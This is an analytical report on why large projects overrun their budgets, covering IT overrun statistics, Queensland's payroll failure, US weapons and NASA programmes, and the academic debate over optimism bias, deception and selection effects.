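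Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and claim that IT project overruns have no finite average. When they fitted a power law only to values above a threshold, the exponent fell below 2 for thresholds between 7.1 and 18.8, and a power law with an exponent that low has no finite mean. But their main curve implies that only about a hundred projects lie above 7.1 and about thirty above 18.8, which is thin evidence for such a strong claim. Actual costs are also limited by sponsors' money and patience. It is safer to conclude that the average of 1.8 is unstable and that a few more disasters could raise it noticeably.

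### Whether the tail really follows a power law

The obvious alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the cost ratios follow a bell curve. It also has a long right-hand tail, but the tail eventually thins out faster, so it predicts fewer of the very worst projects. An earlier study by Little found that delays in 106 software projects at one company followed a lognormal distribution.

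Flyvbjerg and colleagues first tested whether their data departed from each curve by more than chance would explain. The data did not depart significantly from the power law in either of two tests (p = 0.18 and 0.27), but they did depart significantly from the lognormal in both (p = 0.02 and 0.03). When the researchers compared the two curves directly, the power law fitted much better (p < 0.001).

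This is weaker support than it sounds. In the first tests, the researchers fitted the two curves to different sets of projects, using ratios above 2.0 for the power law and above 10.0 for the lognormal. They ran the direct comparison on all ratios above 1.0, where the best exponent was 3.2, so it tested a different power law from the one they published. A lognormal curve that starts at a fixed minimum can also match a power law almost perfectly if its two parameters are free to vary, so it should have done about as well on the same data. It did much worse, which suggests that the researchers fitted it badly.

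For most planners, avoiding the normal curve matters more than choosing between these two curves. In an earlier study that Flyvbjerg and colleagues review, Rai, Maruping and Venkatesh found a mean overrun of 25% and a standard deviation of 51% across 155 projects from an Indian software vendor. A planner who fitted a normal curve to those numbers would place a tenfold cost 17 standard deviations from the mean and conclude that it could never happen, even though it happened to more than one in a hundred projects in the larger sample.

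The researchers also checked whether the tail came from mixing small, loosely managed projects with large, careful ones. They split the sample into thirds by estimated cost and found similar tails in each, with no significant differences. This is weak evidence against the idea that big projects are safer, because the "big" projects were the top third of a sample in which half had estimates below $0.7 million. Delays had a thinner tail than costs, with an exponent of 3.3 for the 962 projects with data on both planned and actual duration.

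### How one fault could spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the tail by the way the parts of a computer system depend on one another. If a customer database turns out to need a different format, every program that reads from it may need changes, and so may the programs that rely on those. They borrow the idea from a model of forest fires, in which lightning strikes a random clump of trees and the damage depends on how many other clumps connect to it.

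The researchers tested the idea with a simulation. Each simulated project had 300 components that should cost one unit each. About half had no connections, 150 had links to between one and five others, one had links to 25, and one had links to 75. The program picked a component at random and gave it an overrun of 0.1 to 280 units. The same overrun then spread to every component linked to it, then to every component linked to those, and so on until there were no more linked components to reach. They repeated this 5,000 times.

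The damage from an initial overrun depends on where it occurs. Suppose the overrun is 20 units. If it occurs in an isolated component, the project costs 320 units instead of 300, an overrun of 7%. If it occurs in the component with 75 links, at least 76 components overrun by 20 units each, and the project costs at least six times its estimate.

The simulated costs followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data. However, the power law fitted only simulated projects that cost more than about 29 times their estimates, whereas the real tail starts at twice the estimate. Roughly 900 of the 5,000 simulated projects exceeded 29 times their estimates, far more than the one in 300 or so implied by the curve for real projects. Even for those 900, the fit was marginal, with a p-value of 0.07.

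The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism on real projects. They had no data on how the components of their 5,392 projects were connected, and nobody in the simulation steps in to contain a fault. They suggest that the similar exponents may mean that managers' interventions achieve little, but the simulation differs too much from the data to support that. The mechanism is still a plausible explanation, and it fits the record of solar farms, where a faulty panel does little harm to the panels around it.

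### Queensland's hospital payroll

*Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) is one of the best detailed accounts of how an IT project fails. Chesterman, a retired judge, questioned the people responsible. Queensland Health, which runs the Australian state's public hospitals, had about 80,000 staff, more than 200 allowances and as many as 24,000 combinations of pay. The state government had known since 2004 that the supplier of the payroll program, LATTICE, would stop supporting it in June 2008, but it did not sign a contract with IBM until December 2007. IBM was to deliver a stopgap replacement by the end of July 2008 for A$6.2 million.

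The two sides gave themselves about a month to define what the system had to do. An executive at another hospital group told the inquiry that this step had taken three years in that group's own successful project. Nobody sat with a payroll clerk to see how the work was done, because there wasn't time. IBM started instead from a system designed for the state's housing department, which had no shift rosters and far simpler pay rules.

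The missing requirements led to some 220 changes to the contract. One long dispute was over who would connect the new payroll to the hospitals' existing finance system. In mid-2008 the state paid IBM A$1.88 million for a resulting delay, and that August IBM reported that it could not complete the application because the finance design was unfinished. In June 2009 the state agreed to pay another A$9 million, partly to finalize the scope, but the changes continued.

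Testers found 2,422 defects. Under the original rules, the system could not enter or leave the final tests with any serious defect outstanding. Officials and IBM let it enter the last round with 11, downgraded others to minor, and in December 2009 rewrote the exit rule to allow most of the serious defects if there was a plan to manage them. In January 2010 the test manager, Brett Cowan, warned that many more problems would appear in use, and that he couldn't say how many or how damaging. David Manfield, an expert witness, told the inquiry that he had never seen such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project.

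The project board switched the system on anyway, on 14 March 2010, more than nineteen months late, because it feared that LATTICE would collapse and leave everyone unpaid. By then a government team had kept LATTICE running for twenty months without the supplier, and one manager involved thought it could probably have lasted another six. Chesterman found that nobody had properly weighed the risk of a collapse against the risk of a faulty replacement. The new system paid many staff the wrong amount and others nothing.

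IBM's price for Queensland's payroll system rose to A$25.7 million, just over four times the original. Under the power law, nearly 40% of projects that at least double in cost have larger overruns than that, so by this measure the payroll project was typical of the group. But the ratio leaves out most of the cost. The state needed about 1,000 people to process each fortnight's pay, and expected the system to cost A$1.2 billion over the following eight years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues exclude operating and maintenance costs from their data, so a project like this would appear there with a ratio of about 4.

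The case only partly fits their mechanism. The quarrel over the finance system delayed work elsewhere, much as a fault spreads in the simulation. But much of the extra cost came from requirements that nobody had identified at the start, and the final failure happened because people relaxed their own rules despite clear warnings. Chesterman attributes the failure to unwarranted urgency and a lack of diligence among officials, which the simulation does not include.

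### Government projects since 2014

It is hard to tell whether the record has improved since the study's data ended. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in overruns between 2002 and 2014. They also cite US Department of Defense figures for 2020, in which 35% of IT projects were within budget, a lower share than in their own sample.

The US government now spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has found for decades that these investments too often fail or run late and over budget, and *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) repeats that finding. "Too often" is a judgement rather than a rate, so it can't be compared with the 1.8.

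Better figures are hard to get because many agencies don't keep track of their projects. MeriTalk's *GAO Weak Oversight Jeopardizes Federal IT Investments* reports that the White House budget office and many chief information officers have failed to carry out legally required annual reviews. GAO's own modernisation programme had completed 39 of 61 planned initiatives by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, but GAO's inspector general had difficulty establishing what they had cost because the accounts merged some of the smaller initiatives into larger projects.

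## The record of weapons and space programmes

Weapons and spacecraft, unlike most railways, often depend on technology that nobody has yet made work. The US government also publishes unusually detailed records of its weapons and space programmes. GAO assesses the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year and names each programme, so outsiders can check much of its work. They can't do this with Flyvbjerg's database, which is closed.

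GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 programmes on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The total leaves out classified programmes and the cost of maintaining weapons in service. Over the past year, cost estimates rose for 46 of the 72 major programmes with cost data, by $122 billion in all, and fell for 16, by $47 billion. Some of the increase came from the Navy's decision to buy more aircraft carriers, not from overruns.

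Major programmes are now expected to take just over 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability. That figure seems to describe programmes that haven't delivered yet, since 17 of these are expected to take an average of 149 months, while the 43 that have delivered took 132 months, or 11 years. The unfinished programmes will probably take longer than expected. The average excludes six that don't yet have new delivery dates, and eight more have postponed tests or production decisions without moving the final date.

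### Starting with immature technology

The Pentagon has tried to speed up its programmes with a rapid pathway, officially the "middle tier of acquisition", which gives them five years to build a working prototype or start supplying troops. Of 40 costly programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. GAO generally calls a technology mature at level 7 of a nine-level scale, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 began at level 3 or 4, which means little more than laboratory work.

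The true number may be higher than 18, because 11 programmes started without anyone identifying which new technologies they depended on. The Army took seven years to identify those technologies for the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, and then found that several were immature.

Programmes that start with immature technology rarely finish quickly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined seven such programmes that had left the rapid pathway, and none was ready for production or use. The Air Force's programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber also entered the pathway, and it will take 14 years to reach a first capability, longer than the average for major programmes.

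### How overlap leads to rework

The trouble often starts when officials fix a weapon's requirements, cost and delivery date before engineers have designed it. Budget rules encourage this. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), programme offices must secure long-term funding early and commit it quickly, or risk losing it to another programme. If only an unproven component can meet the requirement, planners assume it will be ready in time. When it runs late, managers still have a delivery date to meet, so they start production before they finish testing. If the tests then reveal a fault, they have to change the design and repair everything they have already built.

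The Air Force is buying hardware for 30 sets of new sensors for its F-22 fighter while flight tests continue. It asked for the first sets by fiscal year 2028, though it knew from the start that 2029 was the earliest realistic date. When a part failed and pushed the first of those tests from March to May 2026, the programme office kept its end date and shortened the testing. The Air Force also approved production of its T-7 training jet in April 2026, although Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that most development testing won't finish until April 2028.

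The KC-46A tanker, which refuels other aircraft in flight, has reached the rework stage. Its crew steer the refuelling boom by camera, and the original cameras give such a poor sense of depth that an operator could scratch a stealth aircraft. Boeing had delivered 101 tankers by January 2026, when the redesigned cameras and boom had just been delayed by another year. The Air Force keeps buying tankers that it will have to refit. The programme office argues that accepting aircraft while fixing them is the fastest and most cost-effective way to get full capability.

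The office could be right. Suppose a factory builds 20 aircraft a year at $100 million each, starting two years before the tests end. If the tests reveal a fault that costs $10 million per aircraft to repair, fixing the 40 already built costs $400 million. If such a fault has a one in two chance, the expected cost is $200 million, which may be a fair price for having 40 aircraft early. But if the tests show that the design doesn't work at all, the programme has wasted $4 billion. Overlapping production with testing is therefore a reasonable gamble if the likely faults are repairable, but not if nobody knows whether the basic idea works.

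The Army lost the second kind of gamble with its augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The programme produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. After eight years and three attempts, the Army still has no headset it can use in combat.

### The Sentinel missile

An unproven component can be low-tech. Sentinel is the nuclear missile that will replace the US Air Force's Minuteman III, and its biggest problem so far has been the old silos.

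The Pentagon approved Sentinel's development in September 2020 at an estimated cost of about $78 billion. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the programme had exceeded a legal limit on cost growth, and by July the estimate was about $141 billion. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, published by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, gives the increase as 81%.

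*Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that officials blame the civil engineering rather than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of Minuteman's infrastructure, but later analysis showed that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to replace all 450 silos with new ones, and in October 2026 it said that up to 120 of the new silos might need land it doesn't own. *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the change of missile means replacing more than 600 facilities in total, across five states.

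Sentinel therefore followed most of the usual sequence, with a fixed plan, an untested assumption and a late discovery. Production hadn't started, so the Air Force had no finished missiles to refit, but it has had to redo designs, estimates and part of an environmental review that it completed in 2023.

The missile also has technical problems. In its 2026 assessment, GAO counts only four of Sentinel's 15 critical technologies as mature, and several missile components had trouble in ground tests. Programmers have written about 18% of the software. That share has hardly changed since late 2024 because the team went back to working out what the software must do.

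Sentinel also lost its approval for full development as a result of the breach review. The Air Force expected a new decision by the end of 2026 (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*), and on 5 December an official said that approval was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). New cost figures were not ready in September (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). The $141 billion figure is a doubtful guide to the final cost because it predates the decision to build new silos.

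The Sentinel missile's first flight has moved earlier, but its first launch from a silo has slipped by more than two years. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) describes how engineers assembled an inert missile ahead of a first flight in 2027. A year earlier, the Air Force had planned the first flight for March 2028, from a silo. The first five flights will now start from a pad above ground, and the first silo launch is planned for between April and June 2030. It makes sense to fly something simpler sooner, but the two first flights are different tests, so the earlier date doesn't show that the programme has gained time.

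### Why the cost-breach law ends few programmes

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 set the limit that Sentinel exceeded. The act applies to cost per unit, which for Sentinel was the whole programme's cost, including the expensive silos, divided by the number of missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes two levels of breach, each of which a programme reaches by exceeding either of two baselines.

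| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Congress added a comparison with the original baseline to stop officials from avoiding a breach by resetting the estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. Suppose a missile should cost $100 million, and officials raise the baseline to $120 million and later to $140 million. If the cost then reaches $160 million, it is 14% above the current baseline, which is too little to count as a breach, but the increase of 60% over the original baseline is still a critical breach.

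After a critical breach, the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to end the programme unless the secretary certifies, within 60 days of the due date for a new cost report, that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative offers acceptable capability, that the new estimate is reasonable, and that the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it. If the secretary certifies the programme, he or she must then restructure it and withdraw its latest approval, which is why Sentinel lost its approval.

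Secretaries of Defense usually certify programmes that critically breach the Nunn-McCurdy Act's cost limits, which allows them to continue. The Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015, of which 24 were critical. POGO's fact sheet on amending the act says that four of the 37 programmes were cancelled under it, while POGO's *How Congress Can Improve Oversight of Weapons Programs Acquisition* says that one of the 24 critical breaches led to cancellation. The counts conflict, but even if all four cancellations followed critical breaches, only 17% of critical breaches led to cancellation.

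One reason is that the secretary who certifies a programme also runs the department that wants it. Another is that more than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 came during production, when the government had already spent most of the development money and couldn't get it back. At that stage, few rival weapons could be developed and built from scratch for less than it would cost to finish the existing one.

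Some breaches have little to do with bad management. Suppose the Pentagon spends $10 billion developing an aircraft and plans to buy 100 at $100 million each, so the average cost including development is $200 million. If it then buys only 50, the average rises to $300 million. That is a 50% increase and a critical breach, although the total bill has fallen from $20 billion to $15 billion. In 2011 GAO suggested also tracking development costs, which don't depend on how many units the Pentagon buys.

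Leaders do stop programmes, but often late. GAO's 2026 assessment lists three programmes that the Pentagon had ended or was considering ending, after more than five, seven and 13 years of development. The oldest, a control system for GPS satellites, had cost over $7 billion.

Nunn-McCurdy breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in 1997–2009 to 2.4 a year in 2012–2021. Future counts will be harder to interpret. The act doesn't cover programmes on the rapid pathway, because they aren't legally major programmes, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that Congress has raised the cost threshold for major programmes.

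### NASA's ordinary projects

NASA's figures look much better. GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, covers 36 major projects, each expected to cost more than $250 million over its lifetime. Of the 18 in development, 15 had no reported cost overrun in the past year and 16 had no reported delay.

Those numbers make NASA's record look better than it is. Two of the 15 projects had only just set their first estimates. Another five had reported no change in cost, but NASA had cancelled, paused or stopped work on three of them and was still reviewing the cost or schedule of the other two. That leaves eight projects with a full year of usable cost results. A project can also slip only slightly in one year and still be years late. NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft slipped by only a month in the past year, but it first flew in October 2025, more than three and a half years after its original date.

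NASA's longer record is still respectable. GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 major projects that had finished development since 2009 or were in its last phase. In 30 of them, development costs were below the level at which NASA must notify Congress, which is 15% above the baseline.

This is partly because NASA sets its baseline, the official estimate, near the end of preliminary design, when the project team should have finished developing any new technology. Weapons programmes often set their baselines before design begins, so the two records aren't directly comparable.

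### Orion and the Artemis missions

The projects in NASA's 2026 portfolio had overrun by nearly $4.7 billion in total, and Orion accounted for almost 75% of that. Orion is the capsule that carries astronauts in Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Its development was expected to cost $6.8 billion but ran over by about $3.5 billion, or 51%.

In April 2026, Orion did what NASA built it to do and took astronauts around the Moon and back on Artemis II, but it was over budget and three years behind its baseline schedule. The last seven months of delay alone added $261 million, or about $37 million a month, because NASA has to keep paying teams and contractors while a spacecraft waits.

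NASA had already redesigned the later missions. In February and March 2026 it changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit, in which Orion will dock with one or both of the commercial landers. The first landing moved to Artemis IV, planned for early 2028, with a second planned for late that year. NASA also dropped a more powerful version of its Space Launch System rocket, stopped work on the launch tower for it and paused Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. NASA made these changes mainly to launch more often and to reduce risk by flying the same type of rocket each time.

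The new plan removes some difficult projects but adds other work. The rocket needs a different upper stage, so engineers must alter the existing launch tower and the connections to Orion. SpaceX is building one of the landers, and its landing plan requires transferring fuel between spacecraft in orbit. By May 2026, the company had not yet shown that it could do this.

A landing also needs every system to be ready at the same time. If five systems each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is 0.8 to the power 5, or about 33%. The mission can therefore be late even if most of its projects are on time.

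The first landing has no overall cost baseline, so nobody can say how far over budget it is. In 2019 GAO asked NASA to estimate the mission's full cost, and by May 2026 NASA still hadn't done so.

### What a few large overruns do to an average

A portfolio's total overrun can fall without any project improving. NASA's dropped from $7.6 billion in 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2024, mainly because the Space Launch System and its ground equipment left the portfolio, removing $3.6 billion of overruns, as NASA Watch's *GAO Report* records. Orion, the cancelled rocket upgrade, and two late projects that together ran over by more than $600 million will leave next. If nothing else changes, their departure will cut the total from $4.7 billion to less than $0.5 billion.

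Overruns were also concentrated in a few of the 53 projects. Three Artemis projects accounted for nearly $7 billion, almost half of the total. The average overrun was roughly $270 million, or about $150 million without those three. Among weapons, Sentinel alone accounted for more than $36 billion of the $49.3 billion in combined cost growth across 30 programmes in GAO's 2025 assessment.

Large projects can account for most of the overrun in dollars without being worse managed. If nine projects of $0.5 billion and one of $10 billion all run over by 20%, the large one produces 69% of the overrun. Percentages are a fairer comparison, and Orion did badly on those too. It ran over by 51%, while most of the 53 projects stayed under 15%.

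As with dams, the overall average fits few projects, so a planner should judge a routine science satellite and a new crewed spacecraft by different parts of the record. The danger is that every sponsor will claim its project belongs to the safer group. NASA's projects can be divided without hindsight, because GAO finds that the agency struggles most with its most expensive and highest-priority projects, and NASA already puts these in a separate category, usually because they will cost more than $2 billion or carry people.

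## Finding out why a plan broke

An overrun shows only that an estimate was lower than the final cost, which can happen for several reasons. The planners may have deceived themselves, or lied to the people paying. The government may have chosen the project because its estimate happened to be too low. The design may have grown after approval, or the builders may have hit rock that the surveys missed. The cause matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Punishing planners for low estimates, for example, would not prevent overruns caused by unexpected rock.

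### Optimism bias and the planning fallacy

Planners with optimism bias sincerely but systematically underestimate cost and time, or overestimate benefits. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described and named its best-known form, the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. Cantarelli, in *Kahneman’s legacy in project management*, links this to the "inside view", in which planners concentrate on the details of their own project and ignore how comparable ones turned out.

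Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by the date they had given. Even when asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they gave an average of 48.6 days, still a week too short. The students had no grant to win by giving a low figure, so this is good evidence that people underestimate without lying. It is weaker evidence about railways, where teams of engineers base their estimates on price lists and surveys.

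The inside view can mislead planners even if they judge every step fairly. Suppose a project has ten independent parts, each with an 80% chance of costing £100 million and a 20% chance of costing £200 million. A planner who adds up the most likely cost of each part gets £1 billion. But the project will meet that estimate only if all ten parts cost £100 million, and the chance of that is about 11%. The average cost of such projects will be £1.2 billion.

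### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. The best evidence for it comes from people who admit to it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, in their 2018 reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, cite interviews with American forecasters by the planning scholar Martin Wachs in the 1980s. One planner had repeatedly raised a passenger forecast and lowered the cost estimate to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project cost more and attracted fewer passengers than forecast, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. In later interviews by Flyvbjerg's own team, a planner said planners often know a budget is too low, but a high figure would reduce the chance of national funding.

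When one party knows a project's cost and another pays it, the first can have an incentive to mislead the second. Suppose a railway will cost £1.0 billion and bring a city benefits worth £500 million, and the national government pays 80% of the bill. The city pays £200 million and gains a net £300 million, while the country as a whole loses £500 million. An honest estimate would probably lead the government to reject the application, so the city has a reason to submit a dishonest one. *Explaining cost overruns of large-scale transportation infrastructure projects using a signalling game* (2013) models this kind of behaviour as a game in which the two sides have different information.

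The interviews prove that some planners lie, but a few admissions can't show how many do or how much of the average overrun comes from lying. Optimism and deception can also occur in the same project, as Flyvbjerg and his co-authors accept.

Either can lead to escalation of commitment, in which people keep spending on a failing project. Cantarelli explains it with Kahneman and Tversky's work on losses. Stopping means accepting a sure loss, while carrying on offers some chance of recovery at the risk of losing more, and people facing losses tend to gamble. This helps explain why sponsors finish bad projects instead of cancelling them, but not why the first estimate was low.

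### Choosing the project with the luckiest estimate

Flyvbjerg has long argued that honest mistakes can't explain the record. If they could, he says, forecasters would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them. In his 2002 sample they underestimated far more often, and a result that lopsided would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

Eliasson and Fosgerau's *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) showed that this argument fails if the estimates influence which projects go ahead. In an invented example, five roads would each cost £1.0 billion. Honest engineers estimate the cost of each, with errors that average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%. The government builds the road with the lowest estimate.

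The lowest of five random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The winning estimate therefore averages 1.0 − (1.16 × 0.2), or about £0.77 billion, which is 23% below the true cost. The road still costs £1.0 billion, so the overrun is 1.0 ÷ 0.77 − 1, or about 30%, even though the engineers were unbiased and honest. The winning road comes in under budget only if the engineers overestimated the cost of all five, which has a one in 32 chance of happening.

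| Rival projects | Winning estimate below true cost by | Resulting overrun | Share of winners that run over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 11% | 13% | 75% |
| 3 | 17% | 20% | 88% |
| 5 | 23% | 30% | 97% |
| 10 | 31% | 44% | 99.9% |

Picking the project with the lowest estimate from three identical ones gives almost the same share of overruns as the 86% in Flyvbjerg's 2002 sample. The average overrun is about 20% instead of his 28%, but somewhat larger estimating errors would raise it to 28%, so those two figures alone can't establish that anyone was biased. They don't establish that selection caused the overruns either, because real governments don't choose among identical projects on cost alone.

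Eliasson and Fosgerau prove a more general result. In their model, each project has a true value and a forecast value, and the forecasts are right on average. A project goes ahead if its forecast, combined with other influences such as politics, passes a threshold. As long as the forecast has some effect on the decision, approved projects will on average be worth less than forecast. Raising the threshold widens the gap, because a project then needs a larger overestimate to pass. But approved projects are still better on average than projects picked at random, so comparing costs and benefits is still worthwhile even when the forecasts are poor.

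They simulated how large the effect could be, using 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns of about 15%, and errors with a standard deviation of 50% produced overruns of about 30%. When they duplicated the proposals to make the list ten times as long and selected only a tenth of it, a standard deviation of 40% produced overruns of almost 40%. The effect was also stronger when the projects' true values were close together, because the random errors then had more influence on the ranking. For comparison, average overruns in 21 studies of real projects ranged from zero to 50%.

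The sizes of the errors in this simulation are assumptions, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that deception may well exist, and that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. Selection also does not easily explain the worst cases. In the example with five roads, the chance that the winner costs more than three times its estimate is about 0.2%. Yet more than a third of the dams in Flyvbjerg's data had extreme overruns, and those dams cost an average of 3.4 times their estimates. Either the errors must be far larger than 20%, or something besides selection must be contributing to the overruns.

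In 2018, five years after Eliasson and Fosgerau's paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeated the claim that honest errors would be close to random, and didn't mention the objection. They added that the bias had stayed constant for 86 years. If forecasters could see their mistakes and learn from them, we would expect the bias to shrink. Selection would leave it in place, because the engineers in the example are right on average across all five roads and so have nothing to correct.

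A fresh team could separate the explanations by estimating all five roads again without knowing which had won. If selection caused the problem, the new estimate would usually be higher than the old one for the winner and slightly lower for the losers. If the original engineers were optimists or liars, an unbiased team would tend to raise all five estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau also offer a test that needs only data from completed projects. If errors don't depend on a project's true value, the gap between forecast and outcome should be smaller for the best projects, which would have won approval without a lucky error.

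### Changes of scope and the dispute with Love

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame overruns mainly on changes between a project's first outline and its completion. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) quotes them dividing the field into "evolutionists", who share this view, and "psycho-strategists", who blame delusion and deception. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui accused Flyvbjerg of spreading fake news, and he and 13 co-authors responded with a list of 14 statistical errors in the pair's work.

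The first is sampling. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say that 258 projects were too few to represent the world's transport projects and that 383 were needed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply, correctly, that a sample doesn't have to grow with a large population, which is why a poll of Americans needs no more people than a poll of Icelanders. But they also say that any sample size is enough once a result is statistically significant. Significance helps only if the sample is representative, and they wrote in 2002 that theirs probably wasn't. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are right to doubt that it was, but adding more well-documented projects wouldn't fix the problem.

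They also call it an exaggeration that nine in ten transport projects run over budget, and cite the Australian data in which 66% didn't. That dataset is poor evidence because early costs are missing and extremes were deleted. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Love himself found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, even when measured from contract award. English roads, where 42% of projects came in at or under budget, are a better reason to doubt that nine in ten is a universal figure.

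The two sides are partly disputing different claims about deception. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui as saying that there is no evidence at all for delusion and deception as causes, and cite the interviews in reply. As Forster quotes them, they said only that there is no evidence for these as "the main explanations", and the critics accept that deception affects some estimates. The interviews refute the claim that there is no evidence at all, but not the narrower claim about the main explanations.

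The deepest disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors accept that changes of scope, difficult ground and bad weather add to costs, but they don't call these root causes, because planners know that such things happen and still underestimate them in project after project. This argument is persuasive when the extra cost is predictable on average. If railways of a certain kind usually need 20% more work than the first design includes, leaving that work out of the estimate is a bias, even if nobody could have listed the missing items.

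Taken further, the argument becomes circular, because every overrun is by definition an underestimate. If a minister adds two stations after approval, the engineer who priced the original line wasn't biased. But the evolutionists' account is hard to reconcile with the Australian finding that such changes explained only 11% of overruns.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On De-bunking "Fake News" in the Post-Truth Era*, replied that their critics had quietly corrected one of the 14 errors and ignored the other 13. They concluded from this silence that the critics had no answer, but the critics may have had other reasons for not responding.

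They had a stronger objection to a survey by Ika, which the critics had used to defend Hirschman's hiding hand. Project supervisors had rated 161 projects from memory on a seven-point scale, and Ika counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success. Random answers would therefore have classified 57% of the projects as successes.

Researchers still disagree about why plans break. In *The Rise and Fall of the Planning Fallacy*, Ika and Pinto (2025) argue that the planning fallacy is too narrow an idea to explain as much as its supporters claim. More opinion surveys are unlikely to settle the matter. Tracking each project's cost estimate through every stage would help more, because the stage at which the cost rises is a clue to the cause. Love, Sing and colleagues (2019) did this for public projects in Hong Kong in *The cost performance of transportation projects*.

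### Real surprises

Some events would have surprised even an honest and well-informed planner. A project can rarely cost much less than a sensible estimate but can cost many times more, so these surprises raise the average overrun while leaving the typical project near its budget. The information technology projects look like this, and faults that spread between connected components would make the surprises larger. The transport projects in the 2002 sample don't, because surprises alone wouldn't have pushed 86% of them over budget if planners had aimed for the middle of the range of likely costs.

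Whether a plan broke because of bad luck or optimism bias depends on what the planner should have foreseen, which can be hard to judge. In the 1970s and 1980s the US nuclear regulator repeatedly ordered design changes to plants that were already under construction. The first such order may have been a surprise, but a utility that started building a reactor after years of them had good reason to expect another, so a plan that made no allowance for one could reflect optimism bias.

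### Who causes an overrun and who is paid for it

Even when the physical cause of a delay is clear, the company that caused it may be paid to fix it. Suppose a reactor designer sends a factory a drawing with an error. The factory stops work and returns the drawing, and the builders wait for the part. Under many contracts, the owner pays the factory for the idle time, the builders for waiting, the designer for correcting its own mistake and the bank for extra interest.

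In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) modelled who caused the extra cost of a 1980s American reactor and who received the money. They started from two existing cost models of the same plant, in 1987 dollars. The well-run version cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while the typical version cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Including interest, the difference was $1.31 billion.

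| Party | Share of overrun caused | Share received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 41% | 38% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% |
| Regulator | 22% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% |
| Creditors | 0% | 18% |

These percentages depend on assumptions and don't describe any real plant. Rating the subcontractors' skill as medium instead of medium-high raises the share they caused from 26% to 38%. The regulator gets the blame for all rework due to unfinished designs, which would be unfair in many other settings. Whatever the exact percentages, the regulator causes costs without being paid for them and the creditors are paid without causing any, so the share each of the other three parties causes could match the share it is paid in all three cases only by coincidence.

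The type of contract determines who loses money when one party pays for another's mistakes. In the model, under a fixed-price contract, other parties' mistakes cost the subcontractors $61 million in profit and the equipment suppliers $22 million, while the design team keeps $30 million more than it would if each party paid for its own errors. Companies that lose money this way tend to sue. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, contractors working for a fixed price billed the owners an extra $58 million for excavation, saying the owners had given them wrong information about the site. The owners paid half, and the contractors went to court for the rest.

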